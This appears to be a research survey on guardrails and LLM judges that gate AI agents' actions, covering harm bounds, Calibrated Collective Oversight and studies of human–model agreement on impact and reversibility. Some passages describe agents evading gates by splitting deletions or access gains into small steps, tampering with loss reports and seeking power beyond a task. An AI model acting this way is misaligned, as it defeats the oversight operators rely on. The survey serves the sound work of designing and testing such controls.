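A gate that checks one call at a time can let a large change through in pieces. Suppose an agent frees disk space by deleting old customer records, a hundred at a time, from a database of a million. Each call scores 1 for impact, well below a threshold of 8, but ten thousand calls delete every record. An agent can also gain power this way, through a series of minor changes that each give it read access to one more folder, until it can read everything.

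Risks also add up over many actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent whose every action has a 10% chance of causing harm. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm over 25 actions is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. To keep the total below 5%, the risk of each action would then have to stay below about 0.2%, or below about 0.005% in a session of 1,000 tool calls. A rating from 0 to 10 is much too coarse to show such differences.

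The formulas differ in how well they handle this. A starting-state or inaction baseline doesn't reset as the agent acts, so by the five-thousandth call the penalty reflects the loss of half the records. The stepwise baseline resets with each action, but the penalties still add up over an episode, so every one counts against the agent's total reward. If the reward for each deletion slightly exceeds its penalty, though, an agent that maximises its total reward will still delete everything. If the designer uses the stepwise measure as a gate, it checks each deletion separately and doesn't count the total loss.

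A designer can ask the judge to compare the whole session with the starting state, but the judge then has to read a history that grows with every call. A simpler method is to keep a running total of the scores in ordinary software. With a limit of 50 points per session, the agent would have to stop and ask after fifty deletions that score 1 each. An ordinary session with sixty small edits would hit the same limit, so this method causes more false alarms.

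A running total doesn't help when effects don't add. Deleting nine of ten copies of a file changes almost nothing, but deleting the tenth loses the file. A judge can catch the tenth deletion if its prompt lists the remaining copies.

Some harmful sequences contain no suspicious step. Li and colleagues describe an agent that downloads a routine update from a software company's official server. An attacker has taken over the server, and the update adds the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers used for attacks. Each step looks safe because the agent doesn't know about the takeover. The damage comes from a single installation rather than from accumulation across steps. A judge with the same information would allow the update too. Li and colleagues use the example to argue that developers should also work on how agents recover from harm.

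### Blocking an action when harm is too likely

A guardrail can estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, instead of how large its effect is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. Its world model would generate cause-and-effect explanations of the data, and its inference machine would use these to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system could guard another AI by estimating the probability that the other AI's output leads to harm, and blocking the output if the estimate passes a preset threshold.

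The proposal requires a guardrail at least as capable as the agent it guards, so that the agent can't easily get round it. In the short term, developers would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate hypotheses about what could go wrong. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch to approximate the correct Bayesian probabilities, meaning those that follow from combining prior beliefs with the data. The much stronger safety claims are about the long-term system, which would not learn to imitate people or win their approval.

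Bengio and colleagues worked out a bound for such a threshold in 2024. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee goes by the most pessimistic member, it can't underestimate the danger, but it will forbid nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory's pessimism by its plausibility.

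Take the deletion of `orders_2022` again, with three theories and invented numbers:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm from deletion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup works | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| The backup is out of date | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| There is no backup | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

The products add up to an average chance of harm of about 0.13, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would allow the deletion if it used the average. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product, here the out-of-date backup. It gives a chance of harm of 0.30, so a guardrail that uses it would block the deletion. Bengio and colleagues proved that, once there is enough data,

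P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ P(harm | action, cautious theory)

If there is in fact no backup, the true chance of harm is 0.95 and the bound of 0.30 is wrong. The proof guarantees that such errors eventually stop as evidence for the true theory builds up, but it doesn't show how much data is enough.

The proof also assumes that the observations are independent samples from a fixed source, which isn't realistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. A second result drops this assumption. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and calculates each theory's share of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It keeps the theories whose share is at or above a cutoff, and the bound is the highest chance of harm among them. In the example the shares are 1, 0.26 and 0.05. A cutoff of 0.1 leaves out "no backup" and gives a bound of 0.30,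 while a cutoff of 0.01 keeps all three theories and gives 0.95.

For the bound to hold at every step with probability 1 − δ, the cutoff must be below δ times the probability given to the true theory before any data. If a designer wants 95% confidence and started by giving "no backup" a probability of 0.2, the cutoff must be below 0.01. With more theories, the cutoff has to be far lower, and unlikely theories can then block an action.

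Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent didn't know which of 1,024 equally likely rules set the payouts, and a payout above a certain level blew up the machine. Each game lasted up to 25 turns. For 95% confidence, the cutoff would have to be below about 0.00005. With very low cutoffs, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With middling cutoffs, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. Even a guardrail that was given the true rule allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks added up over the 25 turns. This is a toy experiment, but it doesn't suggest that the bound is much better in practice than the average.

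Both results require the true theory to be among those considered, with a starting probability above zero, harm to be defined as a yes-or-no event, and the probabilities for all the theories to be accurate. A language model that answers "3%" when asked about a deletion meets none of these conditions. It has produced a plausible number without listing theories or weighing them against data. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution, how to estimate the probabilities, how to search for a cautious theory while the agent waits, and how to work with partial explanations. They also leave open how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability, and how to allow for an imperfect estimator, whose loopholes an agent might learn to exploit. Although the proof wouldn't apply, a developer may well find it useful to borrow the general idea by asking a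 judge for several accounts of what might go wrong and acting on the worst plausible one.

A newer version of the guardrail, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining. It blocks an action if the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability of harm p, exceed those of abstaining by more than a threshold. Suppose deleting a table has a 3% chance of causing harm and leaving it has a 1% chance. The excess is about 1.1. If the disk is about to fill up and crash the server, leaving the table might have a 30% chance of causing harm and deleting it 32%, so the excess is only about 0.09. A plain 10% threshold on the probability of harm would allow the first deletion and block the second, although blocking the second hardly reduces the danger. A threshold of 1 on the excess would block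 the first and allow the second. Comparing with abstaining again raises the question of what abstaining means, since someone still has to choose the safe fallback.

In their 2026 proof, Bengio and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If nobody mentions the monthly sales report in the predictor's input and it approves the deletion, the proof does not cover that error. They also give requirements, but no finished algorithm, for sorting training text into facts and claims that people have made. *AI Safety* (2026) treats such a predictor as one component alongside independent verification and operational controls, using the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch.

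### Calibrated Collective Oversight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, presents *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, a method that uses overseers weaker than the agent. It builds AUP's penalty from the scores of these overseers, which can be prompted language models, and so combines the formula tradition with model judgement more closely than any other method so far.

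At each step the agent has a short list of options, one of which is a cautious baseline, a0. The agent gives each option a usefulness score, U. Several overseers then score every option, and q_i(s,a) is overseer i's score for option a in situation s. The penalty is the total distance between an option's scores and the baseline's:

Δ(s,a) = Σ |q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a0)|

The agent takes the option with the highest U − λΔ, and a tie goes to the baseline. It then observes a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and adjusts λ:

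new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

α is the average loss that the designer will accept, and η sets how far λ moves at each step. In the full-disk example, suppose there are three overseers who score safety from 0 to 10:

| Option | U | Overseers' scores | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the caches (baseline) | 2 | 9, 9, 8 | 0 |
| Move the table to cheaper storage | 6 | 8, 8, 7 | 3 |
| Delete the table | 9 | 4, 5, 7 | 10 |

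Deleting the table is worth 9 − 10λ and moving it is worth 6 − 3λ, so the agent deletes it when λ is 0. The two are equal when λ is 3/7 (about 0.43), and above that the agent moves the table. When λ reaches 4/3 (about 1.33), moving is worth 2, the same as emptying the caches, so from there on the agent chooses the baseline.

Suppose the agent faces this choice repeatedly with different tables, that each deletion is a loss of 1, and that the other options do no harm. Let λ start at 0, with η = 0.1 and α = 0.05. Each deletion raises λ by 0.095, so the agent deletes five tables before λ passes 0.43. After that, each harmless step lowers λ by 0.005. Ten steps later λ is back below 0.43, and the agent deletes another table. From then on it deletes one table in every twenty steps, which is the 5% the designer allowed.

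As in AUP, the penalty counts change in either direction, so it applies even to an option that every overseer considers safer than the baseline. The basic update rule lets λ fall below zero after a long harmless stretch, and a negative λ rewards the agent for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati also use a version that stops λ at zero, which avoids this.

The guarantee depends on a number λ̄, the weight above which the agent always chooses the baseline. For each option in each situation, divide its advantage in usefulness over the baseline by its penalty. λ̄ is the largest result, or zero if they are all negative. In the example the results are 4/3 for moving and 7/10 for deleting, so λ̄ is 4/3 if no other situation gives a higher one. The theorem is that, after step t (counting from 0),

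average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ0)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ0 is the starting weight, which must be at most λ̄ + η. The proof is short. Adding up all the changes to λ gives

average loss = α + (final λ − λ0)/(η × number of steps)

Once λ reaches λ̄, the agent chooses the baseline, nothing goes wrong, and λ can't increase further. A single step can raise λ by at most η, so it never exceeds λ̄ + η. Substituting this value for the final λ gives the theorem. The proof needs no assumption about how situations arise, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them.

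The bound is loose early on. With λ̄ = 2, λ0 = 0, η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, it is 0.26 after 100 steps and about 0.07 after 1,000. For the first 22 steps it is above 1 and so rules out nothing. An agent can really do this badly early on. Overman and Bayati construct a case with one harmful and one harmless option, in which the agent chooses the harmful one until λ reaches λ̄. With these numbers, it would do so 22 times in a row. A designer can start with λ at 2 instead, which lowers the bound after 100 steps to 0.06, but the agent will then do little beyond the baseline at first.

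### When the guarantee applies

The theorem assumes that the baseline never causes a loss. For a coding agent, "ask the engineer" is usually a reasonable baseline, but an agent that controls a moving vehicle may have no harmless option. If the baseline's average loss is above α, λ keeps rising, and the agent ends up taking the harmful baseline every time. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that finding a suitable baseline is difficult in some domains.

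The theorem also requires someone to observe the loss after every step. Overman and Bayati extend it to delayed reports, adding a term of D/(t + 1) to the bound if each loss is reported within D steps. If nobody notices the deleted table until the monthly sales report fails 1,000 steps later, the bound after 10,000 steps is about 0.15 with the numbers above, compared with 0.05 if someone had noticed at once. Random errors in the reports average out over time, but systematic ones don't. If whoever reports losses never counts a new administrator account as a loss, λ will never adjust for one.

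An agent might also interfere with the reports. Bengio and colleagues observe in their work on the Bayesian oracle that the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. With a low enough cutoff, their method keeps both theories under consideration and can treat tampering as a harm in advance. Calibrated Collective Oversight has no such defence, because it adjusts λ according to whatever losses it receives.

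The third assumption is that every option except the baseline has a penalty above zero. If all the overseers give a harmful option the same scores as the baseline, Δ is 0 and no value of λ will deter the agent. With a few models giving scores from 0 to 10, this could easily happen for a harm that none of them has been told to look for. A very small penalty is also a problem. If a harmful option is 7 points more useful than the baseline but has a penalty of only 0.5, λ must reach 14 to stop it. At that weight, moving the table to cheaper storage is worth 6 − 42 = −36, so the agent gives up a harmless option as well. As long as the penalties stay above zero, the guarantee on losses holds even with bad overseers, but they make the agent less useful.

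Even if all the assumptions hold, a method that learns from losses is poorly suited to rare irreversible harm. λ rises only after something has gone wrong, and raising it can't undo harm such as the deletion of a company's only copy of its invoices. Every harmless step also lowers λ. The guarantee covers only the average loss, so one disaster in a thousand steps is well within a 5% target. Small losses can also accumulate while λ falls, as happens when each step has a loss of 0.04 and the target is 0.05. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and for these they recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

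### Trials of the method

Overman and Bayati's clearest comparison with AUP is a gridworld where an agent crosses a field of animals to reach a goal. Animals are common in summer and scarce in winter, and each step on which the agent harms any of them counts as a loss. With a fixed λ of 0.2, the agent caused harm on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62, compared with 22.9% and 70 with an adjustable λ. The adjustable λ made the agent more cautious when animals were common and less cautious when they were scarce. In one summer comparison over 70 steps, it reduced total harm from 88 to 61, but in a winter one it raised harm from 19 to 55 because the agent explored more. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since each square had fewer animals in winter. The trade-off would be harder to accept if each harm were permanent.

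They also tried the method on text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with labels for ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent and rated about five options per step for usefulness. Five overseers using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, which makes about 25 overseer scores for every move. λ started at 0, with η at 0.1. In the first game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the averages over ten runs of 100 steps were:

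| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a 10% target, the method halved the violations and reduced the reward from 54.0 to 49.0. That drop in reward is smaller than the variation between runs of about 8 points. The drop was clearer in a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, where the same target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and reward from 435 to 332. In a separate trial on code editing, the rate of bad outcomes also stayed close to the targets.

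The violation rates came close to their targets, as expected. Under the equation behind the theorem, the average loss can exceed the target by at most a tenth of the final λ when η is 0.1 and there are 100 steps. In the first game, λ peaked at 0.57 on average with a 10% target, so the overshoot could be at most about 6 percentage points. The rewards are more informative because no theorem fixes them. They show that the overseers could usually distinguish useful harmless moves from harmful ones, at least in the first game.

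The violation rates depend on how Overman and Bayati counted violations. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the option with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. The baseline therefore always counted as harmless, even when every option hurt someone. Because there are 13 kinds of violation, a single loss could be greater than 1, which the theorem doesn't allow. Dividing the loss by 13 would fix this, but a 10% target would then permit an average of 1.3 excess violations per step.

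The labels also came from a language model. The benchmark includes human annotations, but the trial used separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the agent, to label which options were violations. These labels determined the baseline, the losses that moved λ, and the final results. If the model tended to overlook some kind of deception, the agent could deceive in that way and the reported rate would still match the target. The trial shows that the method can keep the number of violations counted by a model near a chosen level, but people might label different options as violations.

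## How far judges agree with people about impact and reversibility

To test whether a model labels actions as people would, researchers have to give both the same actions and compare the answers. Many such studies ask only whether an agent behaved safely. That question is broader than impact or reversibility, because an agent that lies to its user has behaved badly even if nothing needs undoing.

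### Actions on a phone

In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington and Apple asked about impact and reversibility directly. They wanted to know whether language models understand the consequences of tapping a button in a phone app. They drafted a taxonomy of consequences, which 12 experts on language models, AI safety and app interfaces revised in four one-hour workshops. The final version has ten general categories, including the user's intent, the effect on the user, the effect on other people, and whether repeating the action changes anything.

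The draft had only three levels of reversibility: instant, in several steps, and impossible without outside help. The experts found this too simple, because some chances to undo an action expire and others depend on how far things have gone. They settled on five levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Instantly reversible | Switching to dark mode |
| Takes several steps | Restoring a deleted account after confirming ownership |
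| Takes several steps within a time limit | Retracting a message within two minutes |
| Depends on the stage | Cancelling an order, which means a return once it has shipped |
| Irreversible without outside action | Deleting an account that only customer service can restore |

A separate category covers what remains after an undo. For example, reverting an edit to a shared document restores the text but leaves the change in the editing history. The workshops also added the category for effects on other people, which the draft had left out. It includes sharing content, exposing someone else's data, and changing what others think of the user.

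Existing datasets of phone sessions mostly contain browsing and searching, so Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to record actions they would not want an agent to take on its own. The participants operated a remote phone through a web browser and chose from 97 apps, with test accounts for most of them. They produced 250 traces, each consisting of a series of screens and a description of the intended action. The team added 1,319 traces from two existing datasets, AndroidControl and MoTIF.

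Sixteen trained annotators then labelled the traces, with two people labelling each trace and a third settling any disagreement. They rated impact as minimal if they would let an agent act without asking, moderate if they would want to confirm first, and significant if they would want to take the action themselves. The scale measures how much control people want to keep, which is not quite the same as how much an action changes. The scale suits a gate well because its three levels roughly match allow, ask and block.

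The annotators rejected 41 of the new traces as incomplete. They rated the impact of the other 209 as minimal for 56, moderate for 103 and significant for 50. Only 7.8% of the AndroidControl traces and 1.9% of the MoTIF traces were rated above minimal, so Zhang and colleagues tested the models' impact ratings only on the new traces. The table gives the percentage of traces on which each model matched the annotators' final label.

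| Model | No taxonomy | Taxonomy in the prompt | Labelled examples | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text | 32.5 | 44.5 | 44.0 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4, screenshots | 25.8 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, text | 56.0 | 43.1 | 47.4 | 55.0 |
| MM1.5, screenshots | 34.9 | 46.4 | 49.8 | 45.9 |
| Ferret-UI, screenshots | 13.9 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 46.9 |

The best result was 122 correct answers out of 209, or 58.4%. A model that always answered "moderate" would have scored 49.3%, and only six of the twenty results beat that. The taxonomy helped every model except Gemini, which did best without it. Some of the improvement may have come from a clearer answer scheme, since Ferret-UI at first scored well below the 33% expected from random guessing.

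Models often overestimated the impact of minor actions. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's history as significant when the history was already empty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models react to deletion regardless of its effect, because deletion usually has high stakes in their training text. They also suspect that the taxonomy led the models to look too hard for consequences. These mistakes cause false alarms in a gate.

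These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

### Reversibility was hard for the annotators too

Zhang and colleagues tested reversibility only with the taxonomy, because the possible answers come from the taxonomy. This test also included the older datasets, so most of the traces showed harmless browsing. A dash means the model gave no usable answers.

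| Model | Taxonomy in the prompt | Labelled examples | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, text | 47.4 | 54.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4, screenshots | 52.2 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, text | 54.8 | 50.5 | 46.6 |
| MM1.5, screenshots | – | 60.8 | 65.2 |
| Ferret-UI, screenshots | – | 50.8 | 67.1 |

These scores look about as poor as those for impact, but people agreed with each other much less about reversibility. The first two annotators agreed on the impact level in 95.0% of cases and on reversibility in only 55.5%.

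The agreement rate limits how well even a careful person could score, because when two annotators disagree, the final label can match at most one of them. They disagreed on reversibility in 44.5% of cases, so on average an annotator could match the final label at most 55.5% + 44.5%/2 of the time, or about 78%. The same calculation gives 97.5% for impact. The best model scored about 11 points below this limit on reversibility and 39 points below it on impact. The comparison is rough, because a model can probably do well on browsing sessions by answering "instantly reversible" nearly every time.

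The 95.0% agreement is not corrected for chance. If it includes the older datasets, where nearly everything was minimal, chance alone would produce about 74% agreement. Cohen's kappa would then be about 0.8, which is still high.

People agreed better about whether they would want to be asked than about how to undo an action, even though the first is a matter of preference and the second sounds like a matter of fact. This is partly because reversibility had five options instead of three, and the options overlap. For example, retracting a message takes several steps, has a deadline, and has a different effect once the recipient has read it. The annotators also had to know how each app works, and a few screenshots don't show whether an account can be restored after deletion. A judge that rates reversibility from a tool call alone has the same problem.

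### Buttons on websites

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and many more actions, 4,939 from 193 websites. Each action has one of three labels. A safe action has only trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without submitting it. A low-risk action has minor, reversible effects on that user alone, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. A high-risk action has significant or irreversible effects, or may affect other people, such as posting the review or deleting an account. Because a single label covers both impact and reversibility, the results can't show which one a model misjudged.

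The annotators had an advantage over the models. They were trained professionals who could spend up to an hour exploring a website, and three reviewers checked the results. If an annotator couldn't tell what a button did, they could press it and then correct their label. The labels therefore often record what happened, while a model has to predict it from the page.

Without special training, every model averaged below 60% accuracy across the four test sets, although GPT-4o reached 69% on one of them. Accuracy also turned out to be a poor guide to which model would make the safest gate. These are the results, in percent, on a test set of 495 actions:

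| Model | Accuracy | High-risk actions identified | Low-risk actions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 78.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 42.0 | 73.4 |
| o3 | 60.6 | 41.4 | 73.0 |
| Small model trained on WebGuard | 86.7 | 83.2 | 91.6 |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was more accurate overall than the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini but identified only about half as many of the high-risk actions. It may have rated some of the high-risk actions it missed as low-risk, and a gate that also asks about low-risk actions would still catch those. When Zheng and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length, its accuracy also usually rose, but the share of high-risk actions it identified usually fell.

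The last row of the table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, after training on 1,982 labelled actions. Before training, it identified only 20.2% of the high-risk actions in that set. It probably learned where these annotators draw the line between low and high risk, since a small model is unlikely to have learned more about the world than o3 from two thousand examples. If so, the larger models disagreed with people partly over a convention, and a developer could reduce that disagreement with a better rubric or a few examples. The training also taught the small model something about particular kinds of website, because it identified 90.2% of high-risk actions on new sites in familiar fields but only 66.8% on social and entertainment sites, which it had not been trained on.

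Like the models in the phone study, these models raised false alarms. They often rated a click partway through a US passport application as high-risk, though nothing reaches the government until the applicant presses "Submit". They did the same with a "Checkout" button that only led to another page. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models rely on the words on a button and can't predict well enough what the website will do next. This would explain how the same model can rate a harmless click as high-risk and miss a serious one with a bland label.

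### Judges of general safety

Language models already grade many safety tests for agents, including those in *ToolEmu*, a testbed where a language model also simulates the tools. The quality of these graders therefore affects what researchers believe about agents, as well as which actions a gate lets through.

*R-Judge* is a set of 564 records of agents at work, each with a human label of safe or unsafe. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on it in *AgentAuditor* and reported F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records that the judge flags and the share of flagged records that are unsafe. GPT-4o scored 74.6 out of 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.8 and DeepSeek V3 83.7. These scores measure judgments of general safety, so a judge could score well without being able to tell a reversible action from an irreversible one.

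The AgentAuditor method gives a judge a few similar past cases, each with the correct label and an explanation. It raised the F1 score of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on R-Judge from 82.3 to 96.3. Human experts who independently labelled 50 of the records averaged 95.7, so Luo and colleagues describe the method as human-level. But the judge drew on 24 labelled records from the same benchmark, and may have learned that benchmark's conventions from them. On a different set of records, the score was 86.4 with the R-Judge examples, 91.6 with examples from that set and 61.8 with none. Most of the benefit carried over, so the method may help a company that has only a few labelled cases of its own.

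Other comparisons show close agreement on general safety. *Just Do It!?* (2025) had o4-mini judge whether agents that operate a computer had kept pursuing a goal blindly. The model agreed with the majority of human annotators in 93.75% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems respond to physical dangers, checks whether a response identifies the source of the risk and chooses a suitable next action. In one of its two tracks, GPT-5, acting as the judge, passed only 5.9% of the responses that people had failed. *EmbodiSafety* calls this a false-positive rate, but for a gate meant to block unsafe actions it would be a miss rate.

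The judges in these studies had easier questions than an impact judge has. In *Just Do It!?*, for instance, the judge could read all of the agent's reasoning and actions, whereas a gate has to decide before the action has any result. The two experts in *EmbodiSafety* agreed almost perfectly with each other, with kappas of 0.97 or more on every question, but two people are more likely to agree on whether a response mentions a hot stove than on how bad it would be to lose a table of old orders.

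### When people disagree with one another

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows how closely a model's agreement with people depends on their agreement with one another. It revisits 14 studies in which people sorted texts into categories, none of them about agents. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

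In the seven studies where people agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and nearly all the models had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A low score for a model may therefore reflect an unclear question. A model also seems able to agree with people more than they agree with one another, perhaps because its answers lie near the middle of their range.

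Agreement among people can be far lower than in any of those studies. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three annotators the same written instructions and a 56-step record of a coding agent fixing a bug. They had to mark where someone should have stepped in, including any point where the agent was about to do something destructive. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 steps, and all three never flagged the same step. The observed disagreement was 0.274, compared with 0.287 expected by chance, so alpha was 0.05.

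This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single session and one annotator had to start again after flagging 53 of the 56 steps. Timing is also harder to agree on than severity, since two people may both think a session is going wrong and still choose different moments to interrupt. The result still matters to developers of gates, because "when would you have stopped this agent?" is a natural question to ask annotators. Asking them to rate each action separately is likely to give more consistent answers.

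Published agreement figures can also overstate agreement in practice, because researchers often discard the hardest cases. The human annotators for *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of agents' awareness of risk, agreed unanimously on the safety of 70 out of 84 actions. The benchmark leaves out eight ambiguous samples, four because they had no clear user request and four because they allowed more than one defensible label. Leaving them out makes the test cleaner, but a gate still has to judge tool calls when the user's request is unclear.

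### Facts and values

A judge can disagree with people about how serious an action is because they believe different facts or because they care about different things, and the two causes need different remedies. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether deleting `orders_2022` is serious. If only one of them believes that a backup exists, they can check. If they both know there is no backup but only one of them cares about orders from 2022, checking won't resolve the disagreement.

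*MobileGrail* (2026), a safety check for agents that operate phones, has to handle factual disagreements about what a tap will do. Tapping "Delete link" may only open a confirmation box, while tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient sends the file at once. Nobody can reliably predict this from the screen. For such taps, *MobileGrail* keeps the label that matches what happened but accepts either verdict as correct. This avoids penalizing the judge for missing information or teaching it to rely on a second confirmation that may never come. When the environment can supply the missing fact, such as a list of backups, it is better to put that fact in the judge's prompt.

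Luo and colleagues labelled the same 1,476 records by two standards, which makes disagreements about values unusually easy to see. Under the strict standard, annotators treated an ambiguous record as unsafe if it could lead to harm on any plausible reading. Under the lenient standard, they treated it as safe unless it contained clear and direct evidence of significant harm or of a broken rule. They labelled 835 records unsafe under the strict standard and 575 under the lenient one, so at least 260 labels, or 18% of the total, depended on the annotators' tolerance for risk.

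The effect varied greatly by subject. Among the 113 records about controlling devices, the number of unsafe ones fell from 89 to 37. Among the 71 records about finance, it fell only from 47 to 46. People apparently agree much more about what is careless with money than about what is careless with a thermostat or a door lock.

The choice of standard also changes which judge looks best. The table gives accuracy in percent, without AgentAuditor's examples:

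| Judge | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0 | 82.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 5 points ahead of GPT-4.1 on the strict labels and 16 points behind on the lenient ones, so which model ranks higher depends on how strict the labels are. A company that picks a judge by its published accuracy may therefore be adopting someone else's attitude to risk. It would do better to write down its own standard and test judges on cases that its staff have labelled.

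The annotators in the phone study also differed over values. Some pairs categorised an action the same way but disagreed about whether its impact was moderate or significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting users set their own policy on top of the categories. For example, a user could treat an action that can be undone only for a limited time as minimal if it affects nobody else, and as significant if it changes how others see the user. The model would then answer only the questions of fact, leaving the user to decide what matters. This division of work is sensible, but the reversibility scores show that the questions of fact are hard too.

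The low kappa of 0.15 in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery* probably also came largely from differences over values, so more information would not have raised it much. When people disagree this widely, a judge cannot agree with all of them, but it can match the majority or a written policy.

### Missing the rare severe cases

A judge can agree with people in nearly all cases and still miss every high-risk action. *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026) recommends skills for agents and uses a language model to rate how risky each skill is. To check the ratings, two people rated the risk of 120 skills, agreeing with each other in 95% of cases (kappa of 0.93). They considered six of the skills high-risk, but the model had rated all six as medium.

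*SkillSelect-Serve* treats this as a good result because the model's rating was never more than one level away from the human rating. That is reasonable for a recommendation system, but a gate that refers only high-risk skills to a person would have let all six through, a miss rate of 100%.

Kappa doesn't always reveal such a failure. Suppose that people rate 60 of 120 skills as low-risk, 54 as medium and 6 as high, and that a judge gives the same answers except that it calls the six high-risk skills medium. These numbers are invented, apart from the 120 and the six. The observed agreement is 114 out of 120, or 0.95. The agreement expected by chance is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.475, so

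κ = (0.95 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475) ≈ 0.90

Most researchers would call this kappa excellent. It is high because the judge separates low from medium perfectly, and those two levels make up 95% of the cases. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for being one level off, is slightly higher, at 0.91.

Kappa is more useful when there are only two answers and one of them is rare. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, uses one judge to spot sessions in which the user's side of the conversation failed. A human annotator passed 90 of 100 sessions. The judge agreed with the annotator on 77, but would have agreed on 90 if it had passed every session. Kappa was only 0.14.

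The surest remedy is to report the miss rate separately for the most severe level. But this takes many severe cases. If a judge has a true miss rate of p, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n severe cases is (1 − p)^n. A perfect score therefore leaves open, at 95% confidence, any miss rate up to

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A judge that misses nothing in six cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 39%. With 50 cases, the number of significant actions in the phone study, the upper limit is nearly 6%, and with about 300 it is 1%. GPT-5's 5.9% miss rate in *EmbodiSafety* is 3 misses out of 51, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 16%.

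Researchers can collect enough severe cases if they look for them deliberately, as Zheng and colleagues did in gathering more than 1,100 high-risk actions. They argue that even a judge that catches 95% of such actions is not good enough for financial transactions or legal commitments. However, their examples are all buttons that an annotator could find on a website within an hour. The worst actions open to an agent inside a company may depend on details of the company's systems that no public dataset contains, such as which table holds the only record of its invoices.

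## Judging whether an action gains power

Creating a second administrator account gives an agent more power but, unlike deleting a table, leaves no damage for a judge to assess. Agents also routinely gain access during useful work, because they can do little without opening files, obtaining keys or installing libraries. A judge that flagged every gain would therefore flag most of that work.

A judge can count only the gains that the task doesn't need. In *SysAdmin*, a test of AI agents that administer a Linux machine, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) define power-seeking as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. Suppose the task is to create a user called "auditor" who can only read the system logs. An agent that creates the user and also gives itself full control of the machine without a password has exceeded what the task requires.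 To apply this definition, someone has to work out the least access that would do the job, and Azarm and colleagues admit that their judges find this as ambiguous as the agents do.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Formal theory offers two main definitions that a judge might try to approximate. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

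POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals R of [V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

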